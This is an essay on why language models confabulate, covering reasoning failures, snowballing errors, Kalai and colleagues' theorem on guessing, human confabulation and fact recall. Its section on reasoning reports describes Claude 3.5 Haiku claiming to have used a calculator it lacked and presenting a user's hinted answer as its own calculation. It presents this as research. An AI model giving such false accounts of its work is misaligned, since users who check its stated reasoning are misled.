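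The researchers identified three sets of attention heads that perform the task. Heads in early layers convert each token into a variable, A or B, according to which other token it matches. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers look up the corresponding token. To check this, the researchers copied internal activity from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt that had the same token in the last place. The model's output shifted towards the answer the ABB rule would give. This is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require, because the structure of the input, rather than its content, determines the transition.

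Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models on a similar task and swapped the internal representations of A and B. If a model uses the variables, the swap should change its answer to the one the opposite rule gives. The answer never flipped with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, flipped 5% of the time with 100, and nearly always flipped with 500 or more. The 100-token models also solved new problems, so they had found another method. When each token kept the same role throughout training, models could learn which token went with which role, and the flips almost disappeared. These models failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, unless the vocabulary was large.

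So one training method produced associations in some models and rule-like mechanisms in others, depending on how varied the data was. The test proposed by Gottlieb and colleagues can't detect this difference. They do cite earlier work suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind language models, don't bind values to variables, and random triplets are very different from ordinary conversation. But the results are enough to reject the claim that language models can only associate.

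The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models on inferences from "if" sentences in four languages. Some models followed the logical truth table perfectly but missed the extra meaning people read into such sentences. Others departed from the table but kept to one interpretation throughout.

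Nobody has shown that a model takes its premises to support a conclusion in Boghossian's sense, while on Buckner's account models infer all the time. The rule-based account is the most useful for finding faults, because applying it means checking whether the premises or something else determined the answer.

### Conclusions judged by memory

In some tasks, a model's answer clearly depended on something other than the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked three models of the time whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated one that doesn't support the conclusion, such as that Bush resided in Texas. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and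 2.0 times as likely to accept the bad inference when they already classified the conclusion as true.

Changing the names had a large effect too. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid if the names are changed to Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, but only 55.3% with other common names and 66.5% with rare ones. The original names had apparently helped the model recall facts, which it then used in place of the premise. LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so this tendency comes from pretraining.

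The conclusion in such a case may well be true, but the claim that it follows from the premise is false. This matters when a user asks what a particular document implies, because a model with this habit could answer a question about one company's rulebook using something it had read about other companies.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the same weakness in newer models. They used syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has an absurd conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B judged validity much better when logic and common knowledge agreed:

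| Type of argument | Correct when answering at once | Correct when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.00% | 98.67% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.50% | 86.64% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.04% | 100.00% |

They also looked for the cause inside the models. In each layer, they subtracted the average activity for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid, which gave a direction for validity. They found a direction for factual truth in the same way. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction to the models' activity changed their verdicts on validity, and the bias was stronger in models whose two directions were more alike.

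This is a clear case of faulty inference. The model is given the premises and asked what follows from them, but knowledge that should be irrelevant changes its answer. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports it in most of the models tested.

### Errors that build on errors

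Longer answers can also go wrong because each new token depends on the text the model has already written. When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 appeared able to recognise that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues named this pattern snowballing. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three subjects, which were prime numbers, the colleges of US senators, and routes through a list of flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, and GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly. When the researchers asked each model about the false claims from its own explanations, each in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

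Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the limited computation a transformer can do before it produces a token. Testing a large number for factors takes many sequential steps, so an immediate "no" is little better than a guess. Once the "no" is in the text, the most natural continuation is to justify it.

Some of the later reasoning is valid and only starts from a false premise, since 9677 would have factors if it were not prime. The unsupported step is the choice of 13 and 745 as those factors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives an account of snowballing that involves no reasoning, in which a false statement in the text strengthens the association with further false statements. GPT-4's behaviour fits either explanation.

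Researchers disagree about how far errors spread in ordinary prose. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the first sentence of each, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from there. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the accuracy of all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. Longer biographies did contain a higher proportion of errors, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to the model running out of facts it could state reliably.

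Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found more spreading in open models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Difficult topics could produce such clusters without one error causing the next, so Chakrabarti also tested an intervention that used a stronger model's probabilities. It made tokens less likely where the two models' disagreement was unusually large or small, which removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims. Chakrabarti held the average disagreement fixed, but the intervention may still have passed on some of the stronger model's knowledge.

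Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading, because bigger models make unsupported claims at a much lower rate to begin with, and that rate rises faster only in relative terms. In one test, the largest Qwen3 model's rate rose by 153% over the course of an answer, from 11.1% to about 28%. The smallest model's rate rose by only 14%, but from 63.0% to about 72%.

Errors may spread most where later claims depend logically on earlier ones, which would partly explain why these studies disagree. A wrong date of birth has little bearing on which films an actor made, but a model that wrongly says a prime number is not prime would have to give a false factorisation to justify its answer.

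Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a task in which every step has this dependence. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The prompt contained all the facts and the whole plan. If each step succeeded independently with probability $p$, the number of steps that a model could complete with probability $s$ would be

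$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

so a model with 99% accuracy per step would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth turn it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. Its accuracy per step had fallen along the way. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, models made more new mistakes than they did after a correct history of the same length, and larger models were not immune.

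Earlier mistakes in the conversation did not affect the accuracy of models that reason at length before they answer, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. Reasoning first also helped in the snowballing study. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step", the models answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions wrong. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning contained a false claim of the snowballing kind.

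### Reports of reasoning that did not happen

A written chain of reasoning is evidence of inference only if the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and a graph of its computation showed it taking the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote.

In another example, the model had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They couldn't rule out a computation their method missed, such as a preference for numbers close to 1 or −1, which are the most likely cosines of a random number.

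In the third case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model needed to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. Features for 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, which the model presented as the cosine. Suppressing these features moved its answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The same kind of hint did not affect the square root, which the model could compute for itself.

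The calculator answer is a false report of an inference. As far as anyone can tell, the model didn't derive the number from any premises, so there was no reasoning to be faulty. The hinted answer is both a bad inference and a false report of one. The arithmetic is correct, because 4 divided by 5 is 0.8, but the argument is circular, because the model used the answer it was supposed to check as a premise. It then described the result as a calculation of the cosine.

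GPT-4's factorisation of 9677 partly resembles these cases, because it reads as the reason for the answer "no" but GPT-4 wrote it after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues stress that their examples are somewhat artificial and that their method can't explain why the model attended to the hint. Even so, a user who checks a model's stated reasoning may be checking steps that had no part in producing the answer.

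### One-step answers and long chains

The inferential framing is least useful for short factual answers. DeepSeek-V3 may have had no premises about Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and it guessed for reasons related to its training. Calling this a faulty inference from "someone wants a date" to "3 July" would make every unsupported answer a faulty inference by definition, and the framing would no longer predict anything.

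Zhang and colleagues' method can distinguish these cases by asking the model about its claim again in a new session. If the model rejects a false claim it made in a long answer, it had the information it needed and went wrong somewhere in its chain of inference. GPT-4 rejected most of its false factorisations and flights when asked again. The birthday question already asked for a single claim, and repeating it only produced another date.

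Faulty inference accounts for many errors in calculations, proofs, route-finding and judgements about what a document implies, but for few wrong names and dates. It probably accounts for a minority of the errors in an ordinary biography, where Zhao and colleagues found that most of the decline came from a shortage of well-known facts. Its share is likely to fall as more models reason before they answer, since reasoning first helped with syllogisms, prime numbers and running totals.

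Answering many questions takes both a stored fact and a step of reasoning. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had been asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and had placed Dallas in Oklahoma, it could have reasoned correctly from there to "Oklahoma City". Checking the step from state to capital would not have exposed the mistake, because the false premise would have come from the model's weights.

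## Why does training leave models guessing?

When a model's weights hold no birthday for someone, it tends to name a date rather than say it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a base model towards plausible errors even if the training text contains none. They also argue that models keep guessing after post-training because the tests developers use to compare them reward guesses.

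### Judging statements and writing them

It isn't obvious that pretraining has to produce errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free collection. But both are very bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards. A model that exactly matched the real distribution of text would also make no errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to show that a model that predicts well after training on a limited amount of text will still make errors.

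They did this by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Then make up a test in which half of the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it gives every text a probability. Count it as accepting a text if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as rejecting the text otherwise. The theorem is

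$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that it misjudges. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes texts that it accepts and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. A model that misjudges 10% of the items will write errors at least 20% of the time, minus the two correction terms.

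The factor of 2 holds for both ways of misjudging an item. An error that the model accepts makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test. A calibrated model also writes rejected texts 30% of the time. Each of these has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones total at most $|V|/|E|$, and nearly all of the 30% must be errors.

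For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and an abstention. The argument for a small $\delta$ is that a large one would mean pretraining was unfinished. Multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a constant, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would change the training loss, and $\delta$ is the slope of the loss where the constant equals 1. If the slope isn't zero, a simple adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made it.

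The theorem assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible texts. A version with prompts also assumes that the training examples are like conversations and contain the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues admit this is unrealistic. They expect real conditions to produce more errors, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

The theorem is useful because researchers already know a lot about why classifiers fail. Some fail because they can't represent the pattern. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two, so after "out of" they could not use the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Any such model must get at least half of these choices wrong, however much text it is trained on. The miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK have a similar cause, because the tokens D, EEP,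 SEE and K are a poor basis for counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spells the word out and reliably counts one D.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are different because there is no pattern to represent. Nothing about a person's name or career predicts the date, so a model can learn it only from a text that gives it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such a text is missing with the singleton rate,

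$$\text{sr} = \frac{|S|}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $S$ is the set of questions that exactly one example answers.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 800 about celebrities whose birthdays appear repeatedly and 200 about people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 0.2. The model could have memorised those 200 dates, but they indicate how many people it has not seen. Alan Turing devised an estimate in which the share of one-off items in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The next birthday statement therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone not in the training text. If the model picks a random date for each such person, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, for an overall error rate of just under 20%.

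The formal bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. For a calibrated model, a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18.0%. With a million examples, the guarantee falls to 7.7%, and with the 1,000 statements above it guarantees nothing. So the simple rule that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors is an approximation for very large collections. It is a good one, because the proof also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

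Cleaning the training text would not remove these errors, since the bound already assumes perfectly clean text. Adding admissions of ignorance helps less than one might expect. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, which is seldom, because people who don't know someone's birthday rarely mention it. Those who do mention a birthday usually know it, so a model trained to predict their text learns to name a date even when it lacks the information to get it right.

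Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The error rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the error rate. Both results fit the bound, which allows fewer errors when $\delta$ is larger.

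The singleton rate sets a minimum, and some error rates are far above it. The capitals of countries have a singleton rate near zero, and models seldom get them wrong. References to books and articles should also have a low singleton rate, because authors list their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers, but models are notorious for inventing them. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all false. They suggest that a neural network may store such titles less well than a database would, in which case the problem is the model's memory and not a shortage of text.

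### Why guessing scores better

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as an error. Abstaining is therefore never the best strategy. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point.

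Two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues also checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

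They propose subtracting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs $L$ and an abstention earns 0, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is positive only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence threshold $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

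For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2). The expected score from answering is then $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points at 80% confidence and $-0.2$ points at 70% confidence.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score when 80% sure | Expected score of a random birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.99 |
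| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 | −8.97 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some national exams such as India's JEE. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. How confident a model should be before answering depends on the stakes, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the test doesn't state its penalty, nothing indicates how cautious a model should be, and a model whose caution suits one penalty will score lower than another model under a different penalty.

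### A sound guess and a bad assertion

The calibrated learner in the proof helps locate the birthday error. The learner memorises every date it has seen. For someone whose birthday it has not seen, it abstains as often as the training text does and spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Its estimates, including the small chance it gives 3 July, are as good as the evidence allows. The error arises when the software draws one of the dates and the user reads it as a statement of fact.

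People make the same distinction between acting on a guess and asserting it. A doctor who must prescribe something before the test results arrive may reasonably treat the most likely of five infections, even if its probability is only 30%. If she then tells the patient "you have this infection", she claims more than her evidence supports, although her reasoning was sound.

If a false birthday arises this way, it is false testimony by the model, not a faulty inference. The model does not meet Jayanta's requirement that a speaker know what they are talking about, but no step of reasoning has failed. This diagnosis depends on the model's probabilities, which Kalai and colleagues did not report for DeepSeek-V3. If the model had given 3 July a 90% probability, its estimate would have been wrong before it said anything. That is unlikely, because it gave three different dates in three attempts.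 The diagnosis does not fit the letter count, because a sound inference from the prompt leads to the correct answer, 1.

The scoring argument makes guessing look even more reasonable, at least to a test-taker. A student is sensible to fill in every blank on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, and the examiner knows that some of the answers are guesses, but a chatbot's user gets no such warning. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always in exam mode, which puts much of the blame on the people who design the evaluations.

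### Does the theory apply to finished chatbots?

The bound allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining. For a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, $\text{err}$ is zero and $\delta$ is close to 1, so the inequality holds trivially. Kalai and colleagues also describe a less extreme case, a program that answers using a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else. The theorem rules out a model that is both well calibrated and free of errors on facts it had no way to learn.

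They use "calibrated" to mean that a model's answers follow the distribution of its training text. They therefore conclude that a model that has learned not to confabulate should be poorly calibrated, since it abstains where the text would give a date. Such a model could still be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, where 80% of its "80% sure" answers are right.

Post-training often makes models less well calibrated. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore applies to base models. For finished chatbots, such as the one that produced the birthdays, the explanation rests mostly on the argument about tests. That argument is weaker, because proving that guessing maximises a score does not show that developers' attention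 to scores keeps models guessing.

One of their own results also complicates the picture of a sensible test-taker. In February 2026, they gave SimpleQA to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each question. With rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. A good judge of its own chances, told the rule, would not do this. Either the models overestimated their chances, in which case the fault is partly in the estimate after all, or the habit of answering was too strong for the instruction to overcome. (How well stated penalties reduce errors is a question about remedies.)

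Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that giving up calibration would not be enough to avoid errors. They work with an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, which has no prompts and counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training text. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. A model that never innovates never confabulates in this setting, but one that does will, with high probability, also confabulate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone won't eliminate the problem.

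This result depends on the assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can produce a true statement that no one has written before. The result therefore strengthens the case against guessing at arbitrary facts, but it doesn't justify distrusting everything new that a model writes.

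### What "inevitable" means

Several papers go further and conclude that no language model can avoid confabulation. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) argues that this is true of every computable model, whatever its design, training data or prompts. Its proof is a diagonal argument, which relies on the fact that all computable models can be put in a numbered list, and so can all possible questions. The proof goes through the questions one at a time and defines the correct answer to each so that it differs from some model's answer, returning to every model infinitely often. In a world where the truth is defined this way, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

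The argument is valid, but it shows only that such a world exists, and its truths were chosen to make the models wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that infinitely many errors can have a total probability as close to zero as one likes. For example, infinitely many questions are more than a billion words long, and no one will ever ask them. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, even in the world of the diagonal argument.

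Their result doesn't help much with the birthday case. Because they assume nothing about how answers relate to questions, "enough" data has to cover nearly everything users are likely to ask, and the data don't cover an obscure birthday. But they are right that diagonal arguments don't explain the errors users actually see.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that the 2024 proof treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, although a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying it. Xu still thinks some errors are unavoidable, because a useful model has to generalise. If someone tells it that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself, it should be able to work out 1 × 2 without having seen the answer. In a world that keeps changing, some generalisations will fail, as in Bertrand Russell's story of the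 turkey that expects to be fed every morning until the day the farmer kills it. This is a good argument that a useful model will sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't show that the model must sound certain when it is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues take a similar view in their summary for OpenAI's website. They expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. But they argue that confabulation is avoidable, because a model can abstain.

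*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and trying to influence the answer. When they compete over a fact they share, no way of combining them can be truthful, add no unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best possible answer all at once. This result is narrower than the paper's title, since Karpowicz states that it does not show that every model or query must fail, or that the resulting answer must be false.

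One of the paper's examples suggests that a model can answer honestly and still be useful. A user asks how some trade talks ended, and the model has learned that the talks took place but not their outcome. It could invent a trade agreement, or it could answer that the two countries were negotiating and that it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz accepts that the second answer is truthful and uses what the model has learned. Its drawback is that users may find it irritating.

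## Is it a failure of memory instead?

Perception, inference and testimony leave out memory, which a chatbot seems to rely on most when it answers without documents. A model that names the capital of France from its weights is doing something like remembering. But since a model can't forget a date it never learned, giving a false birthday is a failure of memory only if the model learned something relevant and then stored it badly or failed to recover it. Researchers who study confabulation in people, where the word comes from, have had to separate the same possibilities.

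### Honest lying

In medicine, confabulation is a symptom in which patients sincerely report false memories, usually after brain damage. In his 1995 book chapter *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch calls it "honest lying" because the patients typically don't intend to deceive and don't know that what they say is false. One of his patients, HW, was a 61-year-old man with frontal lobe damage who had been married for more than 30 years. HW said that he had been married for four months and had four children, the eldest aged 32. When the interviewer asked how this was possible, he said that he and his wife had adopted them.

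Moscovitch calls HW's claim of a four-month marriage a primary confabulation and the adoption story a secondary one, which HW produced to explain away a contradiction. GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 resembles a secondary confabulation, because GPT-4 produced it in support of an answer it had already given.

Most of what these patients say comes from their real past. Moscovitch argues that the fault lies in retrieval, because patients also confabulate about events from long before their injury, which they must have stored normally. Sometimes a good cue brings a memory back automatically. Otherwise, a person has to search deliberately and check whether the result fits everything else they know. On his account, patients confabulate when the search goes wrong and they answer without checking.

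In 1987, the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman divided clinical confabulation into a provoked form, in which patients give false answers to questions that test their memory, and a spontaneous form, in which they produce false memories unprompted. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces these terms to an older division between "momentary" and "fantastic" confabulation. Kopelman's *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023) describes a patient, C, whose memory had failed after years of heavy drinking. In the early 2000s, when C was 61, he said that the year was 1976 and that he was 42. He also said that he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had held that job about 30 years earlier.

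Spontaneous and provoked confabulation seem to be separate disorders, not mild and severe versions of one. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 patients with severe amnesia and classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false memory. One woman packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she had to feed her little boy, although all her children were adults. Yet she added no false words when she tried to recall a list, which was the test for provoked confabulation. Another patient added 37 false words but never confabulated in conversation. Spontaneous confabulators had trouble recognising when they had learned something. Provoked confabulation was more common in patients who did better on tests of verbal learning and fluency, so it may result from searching a poor memory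 harder.

Patients usually know very little about their own errors. When someone corrects them, they may insist on the story or drop it at once, and they seldom seem concerned either way. HW noticed the contradiction in his account and agreed that it was "a little strange", but still said that he believed it.

### Misremembering and confabulating

Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes confabulation from ordinary mistakes of memory. In a standard experiment that produces an ordinary mistake, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many of them later recall "sleep", which was not on the list. Sarah Robins calls this misremembering and argues that it depends on retained information, since people would not think of "sleep" if they had forgotten the list entirely. In confabulation, as she defines it, the apparent memory is not based on any retained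 information about a past event.

Sven Bernecker also defines confabulation by its causal history. In his view, people confabulate when what they seem to remember does not depend in the right way on an earlier experience, so they would seem to remember the same thing even if the experience had been different. On this definition, a confabulation can be true by luck.

Kourken Michaelian denies that memory needs such a link. He regards remembering as a way of imagining the past, and thinks people can remember an event without drawing on any information from their experience of it, as long as a reliable process constructs the memory. On his view, confabulation comes from an unreliable process, while misremembering is an occasional error in a reliable one.

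These theories are about memories of personal events, and a model's stored knowledge is more like general knowledge. But Moscovitch reports that patients also confabulate about history and geography, so it is reasonable to try applying the theories to a model's weights.

On the causal account, an answer comes from memory only if it depends on training text about the fact in question. Depending on the training text in some way isn't enough, because every answer does. Suppose DeepSeek's developers trained the same model again after changing Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday wherever it appeared in the text. If the date appeared nowhere, or left no trace in the weights, the model would make the same guesses as before, and its three false birthdays would be confabulations in Bernecker's sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy is closer to misremembering. The model had retained his field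 and named a famous paper from it, much as people falsely recall "sleep" after a list of related words.

Michaelian's account is harder to apply because it requires us to say which process we are judging. The same network produces "Paris" and "3 July", and the process is reliable if we define it as answering questions about capitals but not if we define it as answering questions about strangers' birthdays. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that defines knowledge or memory by reliability. The causal account is more useful for finding faults because researchers can investigate whether a model's weights contain a fact and whether that fact influences the answer.

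### How a model recalls a fact

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine a subject, Beats Music, with a relation, ownership. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, do this. For each model, the study used about 1,200 statements that the model completed correctly.

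They found three steps. In the early layers, MLPs add many attributes associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the end of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. In later layers, attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

The researchers located the steps by preventing the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The researchers also converted the subject's vector into scores for words, as the model does with its final vector. By the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages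 about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so enrichment can bring in wrong candidates along with the right one.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for failures at each stage in three models that are now old. They used the same conversion into word scores to rank the correct answer $o$ among all the tokens in the vocabulary $V$, and took its best rank in any layer $l$:

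$$\rho^*(o) = \min_l \, \text{rank}_l(o)$$

They attributed the error to enrichment if the correct answer never reached the top 1% ($\rho^*(o) > 0.01|V|$), and to extraction if it did but the model still answered wrongly.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from failed enrichment | Errors from failed extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
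| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

They then copied internal outputs between runs that favoured the wrong answer and runs that favoured the right one. The early MLPs had the most influence on enrichment failures, and the later attention heads on extraction failures. The two kinds of error also behaved differently. When extraction failed, the subject was usually more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens corrected 55% of extraction failures but only 14% of enrichment failures, so extraction failures may be recoverable more often.

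The division is less clear than the table suggests. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the correct answer only had to rank among the top 320. A common answer such as "English" could rank that high for many subjects even if the model had no specific information about them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that converting vectors into word scores is approximate, particularly in early layers, where enrichment happens. They also write that the models were less certain after failed enrichment, but their figures show slightly more uncertainty after failed extraction.

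Later work helps explain why a model with no relevant fact still gives an answer of the right type. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads whose output depends on the relation and very little on the subject. When the question is about a birthday, these heads would raise the scores of dates in general. They could therefore make a date the most likely answer even if enrichment had added nothing about Kalai's birthday. The paper's preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so this may not be how DeepSeek-V3 produced its three dates.

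### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Newer models seem to store far more than they can readily produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. For a fact about the band Oasis, the model had to answer where the band played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with each question worded two ways.

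GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When they could reason before answering, they still failed on 11% to 12%. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 3 mainly encoded more facts. The share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the version with 1 billion weights to 23% in the version with 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

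The definitions account for some of this gap. A model counted as encoding a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passed all four tests. If it passed each test independently 80% of the time, it would count as encoding 96% of the facts and knowing only 41%, even if the tests all measured the same ability.

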